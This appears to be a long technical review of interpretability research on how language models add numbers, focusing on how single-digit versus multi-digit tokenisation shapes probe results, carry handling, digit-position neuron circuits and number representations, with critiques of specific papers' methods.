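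All the models had four layers, about 3.4 million parameters and the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens: the integers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a padding token. The researchers drew each sum uniformly from 0 to 999, split it at random into two operands, and computed the loss only on the answer. For each of the four combinations, they trained models with 18 training settings and ten random seeds per setting, for a total of 720 models.

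They also reversed the digits of each number, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The first answer digit is then the units digit, which never depends on a carry. The model can add the columns in the order people do on paper, starting with the units, without working out later digits in advance.

The researchers then took the five most accurate saved versions of each kind of model and trained a probe at the "=" token for each digit of the result. The table shows the average accuracy of those versions on 500 new problems and the digits that linear probes could recover from the last layer.

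| Input | Output | Exact-match accuracy | Result digits that probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | Units |
| Single digits | Whole number | 0.989 | Units, tens and hundreds |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 0.986 | Units |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.853 | Units (less clearly), tens and hundreds |

The probe results match the hypothesis. In the models that wrote single digits, probe accuracy in the last layer was 0.11 and 0.12 for the tens digit and 0.10 and 0.18 for the hundreds digit, where chance is 0.10. In the models that wrote whole numbers, probes could read all three digits.

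Training also depended on the output scheme. Models that read and wrote single digits learned quickly with every seed, while models that read and wrote whole numbers did not learn reliably. The two kinds of model that mixed the schemes each trained like the unmixed models with the same output scheme.

### How much the input matters

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance and internal representations depend on the output scheme and hardly at all on the input scheme. Their accuracy figures do not support this very well, because the input scheme affects accuracy about as much as the output scheme does. Writing single digits instead of whole numbers raises accuracy from 0.921 to 0.993, averaged over both input schemes. Reading single digits instead of whole numbers raises it from 0.920 to 0.995, averaged over both output schemes.

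Most of both differences comes from the models that read and wrote whole numbers. Their best version scored 0.894, while the worst of the five versions that read digits and wrote whole numbers scored 0.968. Both groups wrote whole numbers, so the output scheme cannot explain this gap.

Input tokenisation also affected how easily probes could read the answer. In models that used a single token for each whole number in both the input and the answer, circular probes, which look for digits arranged around a circle, failed to recover the result digits. Linear probes did poorly on the units digit, but probes with a hidden layer did much better. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that these models store the digits in a different form.

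That is plausible, because the type of probe can also make a large difference in pretrained models. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tried to read the first digit of the answer at "=" in Gemma 2 2B. A probe that represented the digit as a point on a straight line failed in every layer. Circular probes, probes with a separate score for each digit, and probes with a hidden layer all reached about 92% accuracy.

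*Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which separates the input and output vocabularies, also suggests that both matter. It trained models on an artificial language with three characters. Reading three characters at a time helped models of every size. Predicting three at a time helped a model with 85 million parameters but harmed one with 2.4 million. The addition models have 3.4 million parameters, close to the smaller size, so their difficulty in writing whole numbers may be partly due to their size. Coarser input helped here but lowered accuracy in the addition experiment, so its effect may depend on the task, or on whether the input still includes the individual characters.

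### Normal digit order

Language models normally write the hundreds digit before the lower digits, where a carry may arise. In 347 + 231, the first digit is 5 because the tens digits add up to only 7. In 347 + 261, they add up to 10, and the first digit is 6. The loss in the first forward pass still covers only the hundreds digit, but the model needs some information about the lower digits to predict it correctly.

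Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order, with the four most accurate versions of each kind of model. In the models that wrote single digits, probes could now partly read the later digits:

| Input | Second answer digit, reversed order | Second answer digit, normal order | Third answer digit, reversed order | Third answer digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
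| Whole numbers | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The researchers attribute this to the need to carry. The tens column often affects the hundreds digit, but the units column affects it only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9. This is consistent with accuracy being higher for the second digit than for the third.

A carry alone does not explain all of the increase. If the operands' digits are evenly spread, a model that stored only whether the tens column produces a carry could get the tens digit of the result right about 19% of the time, by guessing 9 without a carry and 0 with one. The models that read single digits reached 29%, so they probably stored a little more than the carry. The models that read whole numbers reached 69%, although they had to write the same tokens, so this difference must come from the input or from chance differences between the few models tested. A model that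 reads 347 as one token may estimate the size of the whole sum, which would also give some information about its later digits.

The accuracy figures from the repeat fit the researchers' conclusion better. Models that wrote single digits solved every test problem, whether they read digits or whole numbers. Models that wrote whole numbers averaged 0.957 when they read digits and 0.899 when they read whole numbers. For models that read and wrote whole numbers, reversing the digits only changes which token stands for which number, so the difference between 0.853 and 0.899 roughly indicates how much these averages vary by chance.

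The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that the output scheme determines which digits a model must have worked out at "=", while the input scheme can affect how well it does this and what else it represents. The models were also tiny and trained only on addition, and the researchers tested them with probes, which do not show what any single neuron does.

### Evidence from pretrained models

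A year earlier, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann had tested whether later answer digits could be read from pretrained models before the models wrote them. They gave Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B sums of two three-digit numbers and trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3, which writes the answer as one token, probes could read all three digits. In Mistral and Gemma 2, which write one digit per token, probes could read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well, but their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer.

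The team proposed that models look ahead by one digit. To choose the hundreds digit, a model considers the sum of the tens digits, $t$, but not whether the units column will add a carry to it. For two operands, it chooses at random between

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 147 + 293, $t$ is 13, and both expressions give a carry of 1. For 147 + 255, $t$ is 9, and the expressions give 0 and 1, so the model has to guess. With more operands, carries can be larger and more sums are ambiguous. For four operands, the rule has to guess for 9 of the 37 possible values of $t$.

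The models made most of their mistakes where this rule predicts them. When the tens digits added to 9, Mistral got the whole answer right in 77% of problems with a carry from the units and 71% of those without one. It scored 99% or 100% on the other kinds of problem. In sums with more operands, the accuracy of the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts.

However, the models did better on the hard problems than they could by following the rule alone. A model that ignored the units digits could not tell the two kinds of hard problem apart, so its average across them could not exceed 50%. If it always added a carry, for example, it would get all of one kind right and all of the other kind wrong. Mistral averaged 74%, and Gemma 2 9B averaged 87%, with 94% on one kind and 80% on the other. These scores are for the complete answer, so the first digit was correct at least as often. Both models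 must therefore use some information from the units column.

The low probe accuracy for the units digit is consistent with this. The only information about the units column that a model might need to write the hundreds digit is whether that column produces a carry. With that information alone, a probe would guess the units digit correctly about 19% of the time, so a model could have and use it even when probe accuracy is just below 24%. A probe trained on the carry would have been a better test.

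Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more gradual account. They studied Qwen3-4B, which writes single digits, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. In its last layer, the vector from which the model writes each digit also reflects an estimate of the incoming carry. The researchers compared this with a quantity they call the carry potential, which adds up the columns to the right and gives each one a tenth of the weight of the one before:

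$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so there is a carry. For 256 + 142, it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so there is none. A model that estimates $\Phi$ with some error will often be wrong on both sums but still do better than chance. This fits the scores of Mistral and Gemma 2 better than random guessing does.

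Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits. In most of its errors, Claude Opus 4.1 carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

Models with multi-digit tokens also have this limit, but it appears between tokens. Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama 3 sums of six-digit numbers, which it reads and writes as two tokens of three digits each. Llama 3 did well when the hundreds column produced the carry into the thousands by itself. When the carry started in the tens column and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634, accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. In a three-digit answer, the tens and hundreds share a token, so Llama 3 has to determine them together.

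### Where to look for neurons

Baeumel and colleagues also tested the lookahead directly on neurons in Gemma 2 9B. Earlier work had found groups of neurons in that model for the hundreds digit and, less clearly, for the tens digit, but none for the units digit. They took prompts such as 347 + 231 = 578, in which the tens produce no carry, and replaced the activations of the tens-digit neurons with those from prompts such as 347 + 482 = 829, in which the tens produce a carry. On average over 200 pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8 points.

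In this example, the model moved from 5 towards 6, although the answer to the second prompt starts with 8. The neurons therefore passed on the carry, not the first digit of the other answer. At "=", Gemma 2 is not yet writing the tens digit, so "tens-digit neurons" is a slightly misleading name there. They seem to help with the hundreds digit by indicating whether to add 1.

Single-digit tokenisation also helps explain the missing group for the units digit. When the model predicts the first answer token at "=", the units digits matter only if they produce a carry, and that carry changes the hundreds digit only when the tens digits add up to 9. If the operands' digits are evenly spread, this happens in 10% of sums. In the other 90%, changing the units digits cannot change the correct first answer token. A search that scores neurons by their effect on this token will therefore find few or no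 units-digit neurons, even if the model has many that become active later.

To find units-digit neurons in Gemma, a researcher would need to search at the position from which the model writes the units digit. For 347 + 231, the researcher would give the model "347 + 231 = 57" and measure effects on the 8. In Llama 3, the researcher would search at "=", because the model must determine all three digits there. If a researcher searched at "=" in both models and found units-digit neurons only in Llama 3, this would not show that Gemma calculates the units digit differently.

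A model must settle all three digits of an answer token, but this requirement does not determine how it does so. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters from scratch on addition, using tokens for the numbers from 0 to 999. When the numbers had up to nine digits, each answer token was a remainder after division by 1,000, because anything larger carried over into the next token. The models consistently learned embeddings from which a probe could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

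When every operand and answer fitted into one token, what the models learned depended on the random seed and the training method, and the same probes stayed near chance. The task doesn't require a model to treat numbers as made up of digits, because it could instead learn how 1,000 arbitrary symbols combine. Pretrained models see numbers in many other contexts, and Levy and Geva found digit representations in Llama 3. Still, finding digit neurons in one model with multi-digit tokens gives limited reason to expect the same neurons in another.

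### What published comparisons leave out

Studies that compare models rarely account for this. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers, which they found by searching titles from four large language-processing conferences for words such as "math" and "arithmetic". Of these, 9.2% mention how the models split numbers, but none discuss it as a difference in what the models learned to write. Another 69% compare the two types without pointing out the difference. Of the remaining papers, 20 use only one type, and 6 include models whose tokenisers are not public.

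The researchers do not claim that the results of the 69% are wrong. The effect may be negligible in some comparisons and decisive in others, but readers cannot tell which from the papers. Even a paper that mentions tokenisation can leave this unclear. Sun and colleagues, who are among the 9.2%, repeated their probing experiment on Phi-3 and describe its tokenisation as different from Gemma's, while Baeumel and colleagues classify both models as single-digit.

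## What changes and what stays between single-digit and multi-digit models

A model that writes 578 as one token must determine all three digits at "=", while a model that writes single digits needs only the 5, so their neurons at that position should differ. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues ran the same neuron search on both kinds of model, looking for digit-position circuits, each a group of neurons that handles one column of the sum. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B have multi-digit tokens, and Gemma 2 9B has single-digit tokens.

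### Finding neurons for each column

The team gave each model 1,000 addition and 1,000 subtraction prompts, each preceded by a solved example. All operands and results had three digits, and no column produced a carry. Each digit of the result therefore depended only on the two operand digits in its column.

For each column, the team sorted the prompts into classes by their pair of digits. In the units column, 347 + 231 belongs to class 71, together with 217 + 651. The Fisher score then measures how well a neuron's activation separates these classes:

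$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c (\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c \sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the neuron's average activation on them, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of its activation within the class, and $\mu$ is its average activation over all prompts. The score is high if the activation differs a lot between digit pairs and little among prompts with the same pair.

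A score of $F$ means that the digit pair in one column accounts for $F/(1+F)$ of the neuron's total variance, because the score's numerator and denominator add up to that total. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a third of the variance, and a score of 1 to half.

The researchers tried seven thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and put every neuron above the threshold into the circuit for that column. They searched only the layers after attention heads had brought the operands to the last token. In Llama 3 8B, these layers start at 15 or 16, depending on the operand.

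### Swapping one digit

A high Fisher score shows that a neuron's activation varies with certain digits, but not that the answer depends on that neuron. The team therefore patched one circuit at a time with activations from a second problem. In their illustration, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578 and receives the units-circuit activations from 261 + 512 = 773. Its answer changes to 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773.

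The full experiment used 200 pairs of problems for each condition. The table shows how many percentage points the intended mixed answer gained, then the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which that answer became the model's answer. These results are for pairs with the same first operand and use the best threshold for each circuit.

| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
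| Llama 3 8B, addition | +30.9 (51%) | +22.8 (33%) | +45.6 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | +28.5 (49%) | +14.4 (19.5%) | +36.3 (51%) |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | +23.2 (24%) | +17.7 (15%) | +29.7 (33.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | +20.8 (20.5%) | +11.3 (7.5%) | +15.9 (10.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | +27.8 (44%) | +42.6 (54%) | +37.4 (51.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | +50.3 (64%) | +44.7 (53%) | +45.3 (54.5%) |

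In every row, the intended answer gained more than any other mixture of the two results. This is good evidence that the groups affect different digits. A model that treated 578 as an indivisible symbol would be unlikely to answer 573.

The separation is incomplete. When the researchers swapped the units circuit in Llama 3 8B, the answer that took both its units and tens digits from the second problem gained 10.6 points. In OLMo 2, the same swap raised the answer with a new hundreds digit and the old units digit by 11.3 points. The swaps also did some general damage. In Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 78.9 points after the units swap, but all seven mixtures together gained only about 49. The other 30 points went to answers that don't combine the two results.

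### What happens to a carry

Since the search used only prompts without carries, the team tested carries separately in Llama 3 8B. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the units-circuit activations with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the circuit passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. If it passed on only the digit, the answer should become 572. They did the same for the tens circuit with 347 + 482 = 829, where the answer should become 628 with the carry and 528 without it.

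The answers that omit the carry, 572 and 528, gained the most probability, and those that include it gained much less. The team concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

The search was unlikely to find those mechanisms, because a neuron that responds only when a column adds up to 10 or more would have stayed inactive on all 1,000 addition prompts. Carry information is present in these layers. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on the last token of the prompt in Llama 3 8B Instruct. By layer 19, the probes could detect carries from all three columns almost perfectly. The carry test shows only that this information is not transferred along with the digit circuits.

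Gemma 2 behaves differently in nearly the same test. As described above, patching its tens-digit neurons from 347 + 482 moved the first digit of the answer from 5 towards 6. These neurons share a label with the ones that change the tens digit in Llama 3 because the search sorts neurons by the digits they respond to, not by how they affect the answer.

### Three circuits or one

In Gemma 2, the search found a hundreds circuit that included 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer on average and lasted until the final layer. The tens circuit was large from layer 28 to layer 31 and then shrank drastically. No neuron qualified for a units circuit.

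*Modular Arithmetic* states in its abstract that digit-position circuits exist independently of model size and tokenisation. A year later, in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues described the same results as three circuits in models with multi-digit tokens and only one in models with single-digit tokens. The two statements are compatible because Gemma, which uses single-digit tokens, still has at least one such circuit, though fewer than the multi-digit models.

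The count of "only one" leaves out Gemma's short-lived tens circuit, which the 2025 appendix includes. It also covers only the "=" position, and Gemma may have neurons for the later digits at the positions where it writes them. A multi-digit model therefore computes three columns per forward pass, while Gemma computes one column and checks for a carry, as one would expect if the output token determines the task.

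Gemma's hundreds circuit contains most of the neurons in each layer, so the word "circuit" means little here. Swapping in the circuit's activations from another problem raised the probability of that problem's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points, but the researchers called this test "somewhat trivial" because it replaced so many neurons. In problems without carries, the hundreds digits also fully determine the first answer token. A neuron that only helps to write a 5 would therefore get a high score for the hundreds column, just like one that adds 3 and 2.

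Only one model in the comparison uses single-digit tokens, and it also differs from the others in architecture and training data. According to the 2026 paper itself, the evidence is indirect.

### Sums and operand digits get the same score

The Fisher score's classes are pairs of operand digits, such as 7 and 1, rather than sums, such as 8. A neuron can separate these pairs without adding the digits.

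Suppose one neuron is active whenever the first operand ends in 2, and another whenever the sum ends in 7. With no carries, there are 55 possible pairs of units digits. Eight of them start with 2 (2 + 0 to 2 + 7), and eight add up to 7 (0 + 7 to 7 + 0). If all pairs are equally common and both neurons are equally noisy, the neurons get the same score even though one tracks an operand and the other tracks the result.

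Leaving out carries isolates the columns from each other but makes this confound worse. In ordinary addition with evenly spread digits, the units digit of the result is independent of each operand's units digit, because every operand digit leads to every result digit equally often. Without carries, a large operand digit forces a large result digit in the same column, and the two have a correlation of 0.5.

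The published examples suggest that the circuits contain both neurons that respond to operand digits and neurons that respond to result digits. In Llama 3 8B, a units-circuit neuron in layer 15 responds when the second operand ends in 2, and a tens-circuit neuron in layer 17 responds when the first operand has a 0 in the tens place. Another units-circuit neuron, in layer 21, responds when the result ends in 6. Earlier neurons may respond to operand digits and later ones to the result, but a few examples cannot establish this pattern.

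The swaps do not show whether the units neurons represent the result digit or an operand digit either, because both problems in a pair shared an operand. For example, 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685 share the operand 123. If the units neurons represent the result digit, swapping their activations from the second problem into the first brings in a 5, and the answer becomes 575. If they represent only the second operand's last digit, the swap brings in a 2, later neurons add 3 and 2, and the answer is again 575. The pair in the team's illustration, 347 + 231 and 261 + 512, would be more informative because both operands have different digits. There, swapping the result's units digit would give 573, while swapping only the first operand's units digit would give 572.

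A later study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), used classes that avoid this problem. It traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 pairs of operands from 0 to 99. These pairs include sums that carry, so a neuron that responds only to one operand's last digit cannot predict the last digit of the sum. The study still found neurons that predict it, such as one in layer 21, and others that predict the tens digit, such as one in layer 28. These neurons follow the result and not just an operand digit, though they could still be tracking the answer token.

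### Why the search selects so many neurons

In Llama 3 8B, the three addition circuits together contain an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each layer, or about 8,600 out of 14,336. Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons per layer in their patching search, which was enough for high faithfulness. The core may be even smaller, because when Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons separately for ordinary notation, code and word problems, the rankings agreed best at around 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

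An activation unrelated to the units digits would score about 0.06 on 1,000 prompts with 55 classes, far below the thresholds, so chance does not explain the high number.

A better explanation is that the prompts within one set differ only in their six operand digits, so these digits account for all of the variation in every neuron. The score only measures how that variation is divided among the columns. If a neuron responded equally and separately to all three columns, each column would account for a third of the variation, and the neuron would score 0.5 on every one. The team used 0.5 as the threshold for the tens circuit in Llama 3 8B, so a neuron can be included in that circuit without responding more strongly to the tens column than to the others.

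The score also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron affects the answer. If a neuron's activation were a thousand times smaller, the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor, so its score would stay the same. But its effect on the output would nearly vanish, and patching would rank it near the bottom.

One search finds that about 60% of the neurons vary noticeably with the digits of some column, while the other finds a much smaller set that is enough to produce the answers. Many neurons in the larger group may only reflect the operands that attention heads have copied to that position. The swaps show that each group includes neurons that affect the answers, but they don't show that most neurons in either group do.

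The same reasoning applies to Gemma. The digit positions share each neuron's variance, so when the units digits have little influence at "=", the hundreds digits account for a larger share and more neurons pass the hundreds threshold. The weak influence of the units digits therefore partly explains both the huge hundreds circuit and the empty units circuit. Since the lowest threshold was 0.4, an empty units circuit means that the units digits account for less than about 29% of the variance in every neuron, but they could still have some effect.

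This also weakens another argument for separate circuits. The team found that at thresholds of 0.7 and above, the circuits in Llama 3 8B share less than 2% of their neurons, and took this as a first sign of modularity. But a score of 0.7 means one column accounts for 41% of the variation, so a neuron could belong to two circuits only if two columns, each acting separately, accounted for at least 82% of its variation. Few neurons could meet that condition, however the model does addition.

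### Do addition and subtraction share neurons?

A neuron that only reads an operand digit, or only helps to write a result digit, should be useful for both addition and subtraction. If the two operations used different neurons, that would be evidence that the neurons depend on the operation.

Baeumel and colleagues compared the highest-scoring neurons for the two operations in Llama 3 8B. On average, the operations shared 19% of their top 100 neurons per layer for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. They concluded that the circuits are largely distinct, but the overlap is far above chance, since two random lists of 100 neurons would share less than 1%. In some middle layers, the operations shared more than 40% of their top neurons for the hundreds digit.

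The lists of 1,000 neurons are also probably much shorter than that, perhaps because they include only neurons above a threshold. In layer 15, the two tens lists share two neurons at a nominal length of 50 and still only two at 1,000, whereas two random lists of 1,000 neurons from that layer would share about 70. If some lists have fewer than 100 neurons, the averages above are too low as well.

### Heuristic neurons as fragments of digit circuits

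Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues are partly fragments of digit-position circuits. On this view, a neuron labelled "result between 900 and 999" belongs to the hundreds circuit because it responds to a 9 in the hundreds place. A neuron that responds to even results would belong to the units circuit, because the last digit determines whether a number is even. The bag of heuristics and the digit circuits would then be two descriptions of the same mechanism.

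The researchers took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each column in each of ten layers of Llama 3 8B, 600 selections in all, and plotted their activations against the operand digits. Many showed clear patterns of the kinds Nikankin and colleagues list. The patterns usually matched the column. For example, a neuron that responded to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit, and one that responded to even results was in the units circuit.

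This makes the idea plausible, but the way the neurons were selected favours it. The researchers chose neurons that respond strongly to the digits of one column and plotted their responses against digits. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180, or to multiples of 13, would be unlikely to be selected, and a plot with single digits on its axes could not show its pattern clearly. Nikankin and colleagues reported neurons of both kinds.

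A fairer test would start from neurons that patching had identified as important and measure how much of their activation the digits of a single column explain. Checking only whether these neurons belong to a digit circuit would not be enough, because about 60% of all neurons in these layers belong to one.

### Number codes in both kinds of model

Below the level of circuits, the two kinds of model have more in common. As well as testing Llama 3 8B, Levy and Geva trained their circular probes on Mistral 7B, which reads one digit at a time. For a digit $t$, the probe had to map the model's internal vector to this point on a circle:

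$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

The researchers used the numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on 200 of them left out of training. From layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered every digit 92% of the time in Mistral, almost the same as in Llama 3. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, although it was somewhat higher in base 5.

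For Mistral, Levy and Geva used the vector at the last digit. For 347, the vector at the 7 must also contain the 3 and the 4, which attention heads can copy from the earlier tokens. Llama 3 starts with a single vector for 347. After a few layers, both models have all three digits in one vector. Levy and Geva edited the digits only in Llama 3, so for Mistral they showed that the digits are readable, but not that the model uses them.

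*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes the codes as waves. It found that a few repeating patterns describe most of the structure in number embeddings, and that models trained from scratch on addition became much more accurate when they started with number embeddings from a pretrained model.

Waves and digits may be two descriptions of the same code. Suppose a model stores only a wave with period 100, which places a number on a circle according to its last two digits. The number 347 is then 47 hundredths of the way round. All numbers with a 4 in the tens place lie between 40 and 49 hundredths, so a probe can rotate the circle slightly and read the tens digit without error. Levy and Geva's edit would also work. It turns the circle by half, which moves 47 to 97 and changes the tens digit from 4 to 9, but not the units digit. Neither the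 probe nor the edit would therefore show whether the model stores a tens digit or a wave.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that wave-like number codes are very similar across models. They compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight, which was not true of random word pieces. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement. All three families use single tokens for the numbers from 0 to 999, so the study shows that the codes are shared within one tokenisation scheme but does not test whether they persist under a different one.

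*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tried to read the last digit of a count from the internal vectors of several newer models, which probably use different tokenisation schemes. In the second half of the network, accuracy was 33% to 42% in two gpt-oss models from OpenAI and 61% to 85% in Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and one other model. With shuffled labels, it was at most 22%. Earlier Gemma and Qwen models used single-digit tokens, so the higher figures may reflect tokenisation, but the models differ in many other ways. With one exception in Gemma 4, the study found no sign that the digit and wave codes affected the models' answers.

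### Where digit structure comes from when numbers are whole

Llama 3 receives 347 as a single token, so its digit codes cannot come from an input already split into 3, 4 and 7. The model has to learn from other evidence that 347 and 357 share two digits.

Ordinary text can provide this evidence. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on web text with the Llama 3 tokeniser, and altered the text in several ways. They then tested whether probes could use a number's embedding to recover its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit.

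| Change to the training text | Probe results |
|---|---|
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | Still good |
| Only 64 tokens of context | Still good |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | Much weaker for 5 and 10 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | Large drop |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The models therefore learned the last digit partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby, because frequencies alone were not enough. For example, a model may learn that prices often end in 9 and that lists of round numbers end in 0 without seeing those digits as separate tokens. The last digit gives no information about the tens and hundreds digits, which Levy and Geva could also read, so it explains only part of the structure.

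Remainder codes may also come from learning arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found them in models trained only on addition, but reliably only when answers could take up more than one token.

Levy and Geva also suggest that models use digit codes because such codes resist noise. If a model stored 120 as a single quantity, a 1% error could turn it into 121. The same relative error in each digit would be too small to change any of them, so the model could still recover 120. This would favour digit codes under any tokenisation, but they did not test the hypothesis.

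Even when 347 is a single token, its vector already encodes, before any addition takes place, that the number ends in 7. If an attention head copies that vector to the "=" position, a neuron there can respond to the 7 without doing any arithmetic.

### Neuron studies of single-digit models

Few studies have searched for individual arithmetic neurons in models with single-digit tokens. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, studied the original Llama-7B, which writes the answer to 15 + 32 as two tokens, 4 and then 7. They first disabled one attention head at a time. Disabling the most important head for addition reduced accuracy on sums of two-digit numbers from 96.8% to 42.9%.

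They then looked for the neurons whose contribution to the answer fell most when this head was removed. For 3 + 5, the neuron with the largest drop was in layer 28. According to the logit lens, it promotes "8", "eight", "VIII", "huit", "acht" and "otto". Its activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95 without the head. Another important neuron, in layer 25, promotes words for four, six, eight and twelve, much like the neurons for even results in Llama 3.

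On one-digit addition and subtraction, disabling the 99 most important neurons for each problem reduced accuracy by 100%, while disabling all the other neurons in the later layers reduced it by only 3.9%. As in Llama 3, a small set of neurons seems to be enough. Yu and Ananiadou chose the neurons separately for each problem, so the result does not show that the same 99 neurons handle every problem.

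The layer-28 neuron looks more like an answer neuron than an addition neuron. Its link to words for eight in several languages isn't specific to adding 3 and 5, and it would be just as useful for 9 − 1. It does represent more than one token, since "8" and "acht" are different tokens with the same meaning. Yu and Ananiadou also found that an important neuron in layer 19 helps activate those in layers 25 and 28, so the later neurons may mostly strengthen an answer that is already present.

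The same mechanism reportedly appears in GPT-J, which has multi-digit tokens. This is little evidence about the effect of tokenisation, because 3, 5 and 8 are single tokens in both GPT-J and the single-digit model. The two tokenisation schemes differ only for numbers with more than one digit.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, studied attention heads and whole MLP layers, rather than single neurons, in Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B. Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect, and these focused on the operands and the operator. In Llama 2 7B, MLPs had almost no direct effect before layer 17 and a much larger one afterwards. For 4 + 3, the tokens 3 and 4 ranked highest after layers 17 and 19, and 7 ranked highest in later layers. The neighbouring answers 6 and 8 also rose before falling again.

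Llama 2's process closely resembles that of Llama 3 8B, where a few heads also bring in the operands and probes can read the answer from layer 16 onwards. Both models have 32 layers, so the same broad steps occur at about the same depth under both tokenisation schemes, although Llama 2 needs only the first digit of the answer.

Researchers have not established whether single-digit models have separate neurons for separate columns. Gemma might use one set at "=" for the hundreds digit and others later for the tens and units, or it might use the same neurons for whichever digit comes next. If it reuses them, "hundreds circuit" would be the wrong name. Yu and Ananiadou report a result consistent with reuse: disabling the main addition head reduced accuracy by 46.5% for one-digit sums, 58.4% for two-digit sums and 52.5% for three-digit sums. They infer that longer sums depend on the same memorised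 one-digit facts. To find out whether the neurons are also the same, researchers would have to run the search at every position where the model writes a digit and compare the results.

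## Left-to-right and right-to-left grouping in longer numbers

Most of the neuron studies described so far kept operands and answers below 1,000, so in models with multi-digit tokens each number took a single token. Longer numbers need several tokens even in these models, and the model has to match the chunks of one number with those of the other. A sum like 347 + 231 = 578 doesn't require this matching, so a neuron found on such sums may do something else, or nothing at all, when the numbers get longer.

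### One sum, cut both ways

| Grouping | 5678 | 6789 | 12467 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left | 5 · 678 | 6 · 789 | 12 · 467 |
| Left-to-right | 567 · 8 | 678 · 9 | 124 · 67 |

With right-to-left grouping, the sum 5678 + 6789 = 12467 works like column addition, with 1,000 in place of 10. The last chunks add up to 678 + 789 = 1467, which gives 467 and a carry of 1. The first chunks then give 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the operand chunks, counted from the right, and $k_i$ is the incoming carry, the answer chunk $s_i$ and the next carry are

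$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + k_i) \bmod 1000, \qquad k_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + k_i}{1000} \right\rfloor$$

Left-to-right grouping splits 5678 into 567 and 8, and 6789 into 678 and 9, so the first chunk of each operand counts tens. These first chunks add up to 1245, or 1246 with the carry from 8 + 9. A token holds at most three digits, so the answer, 12467, is split into 124 and 67, and its first chunk counts hundreds. The second chunk combines the 6 from the sum of the first operand chunks with the 7 from 8 + 9.

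Left-to-right chunks can also line up if the answer has no more digits than the operands. For 1234 + 2345 = 3579, the chunks are 123 · 4, 234 · 5 and 357 · 9. So whether a model can add chunk by chunk depends on the lengths of all three numbers, and it has to determine the length of the answer before it outputs the first token.

### The effect on accuracy

Singh and Strouse (2024) were the first to study this effect, in *Tokenization counts*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which group digits from the left. OpenAI's interface accepts text but not tokens, so they forced right-to-left grouping by adding commas, writing 8302080 as 8,302,080. This works because each comma becomes its own token. The test had 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, and each prompt included eight solved examples in the same format. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from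 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

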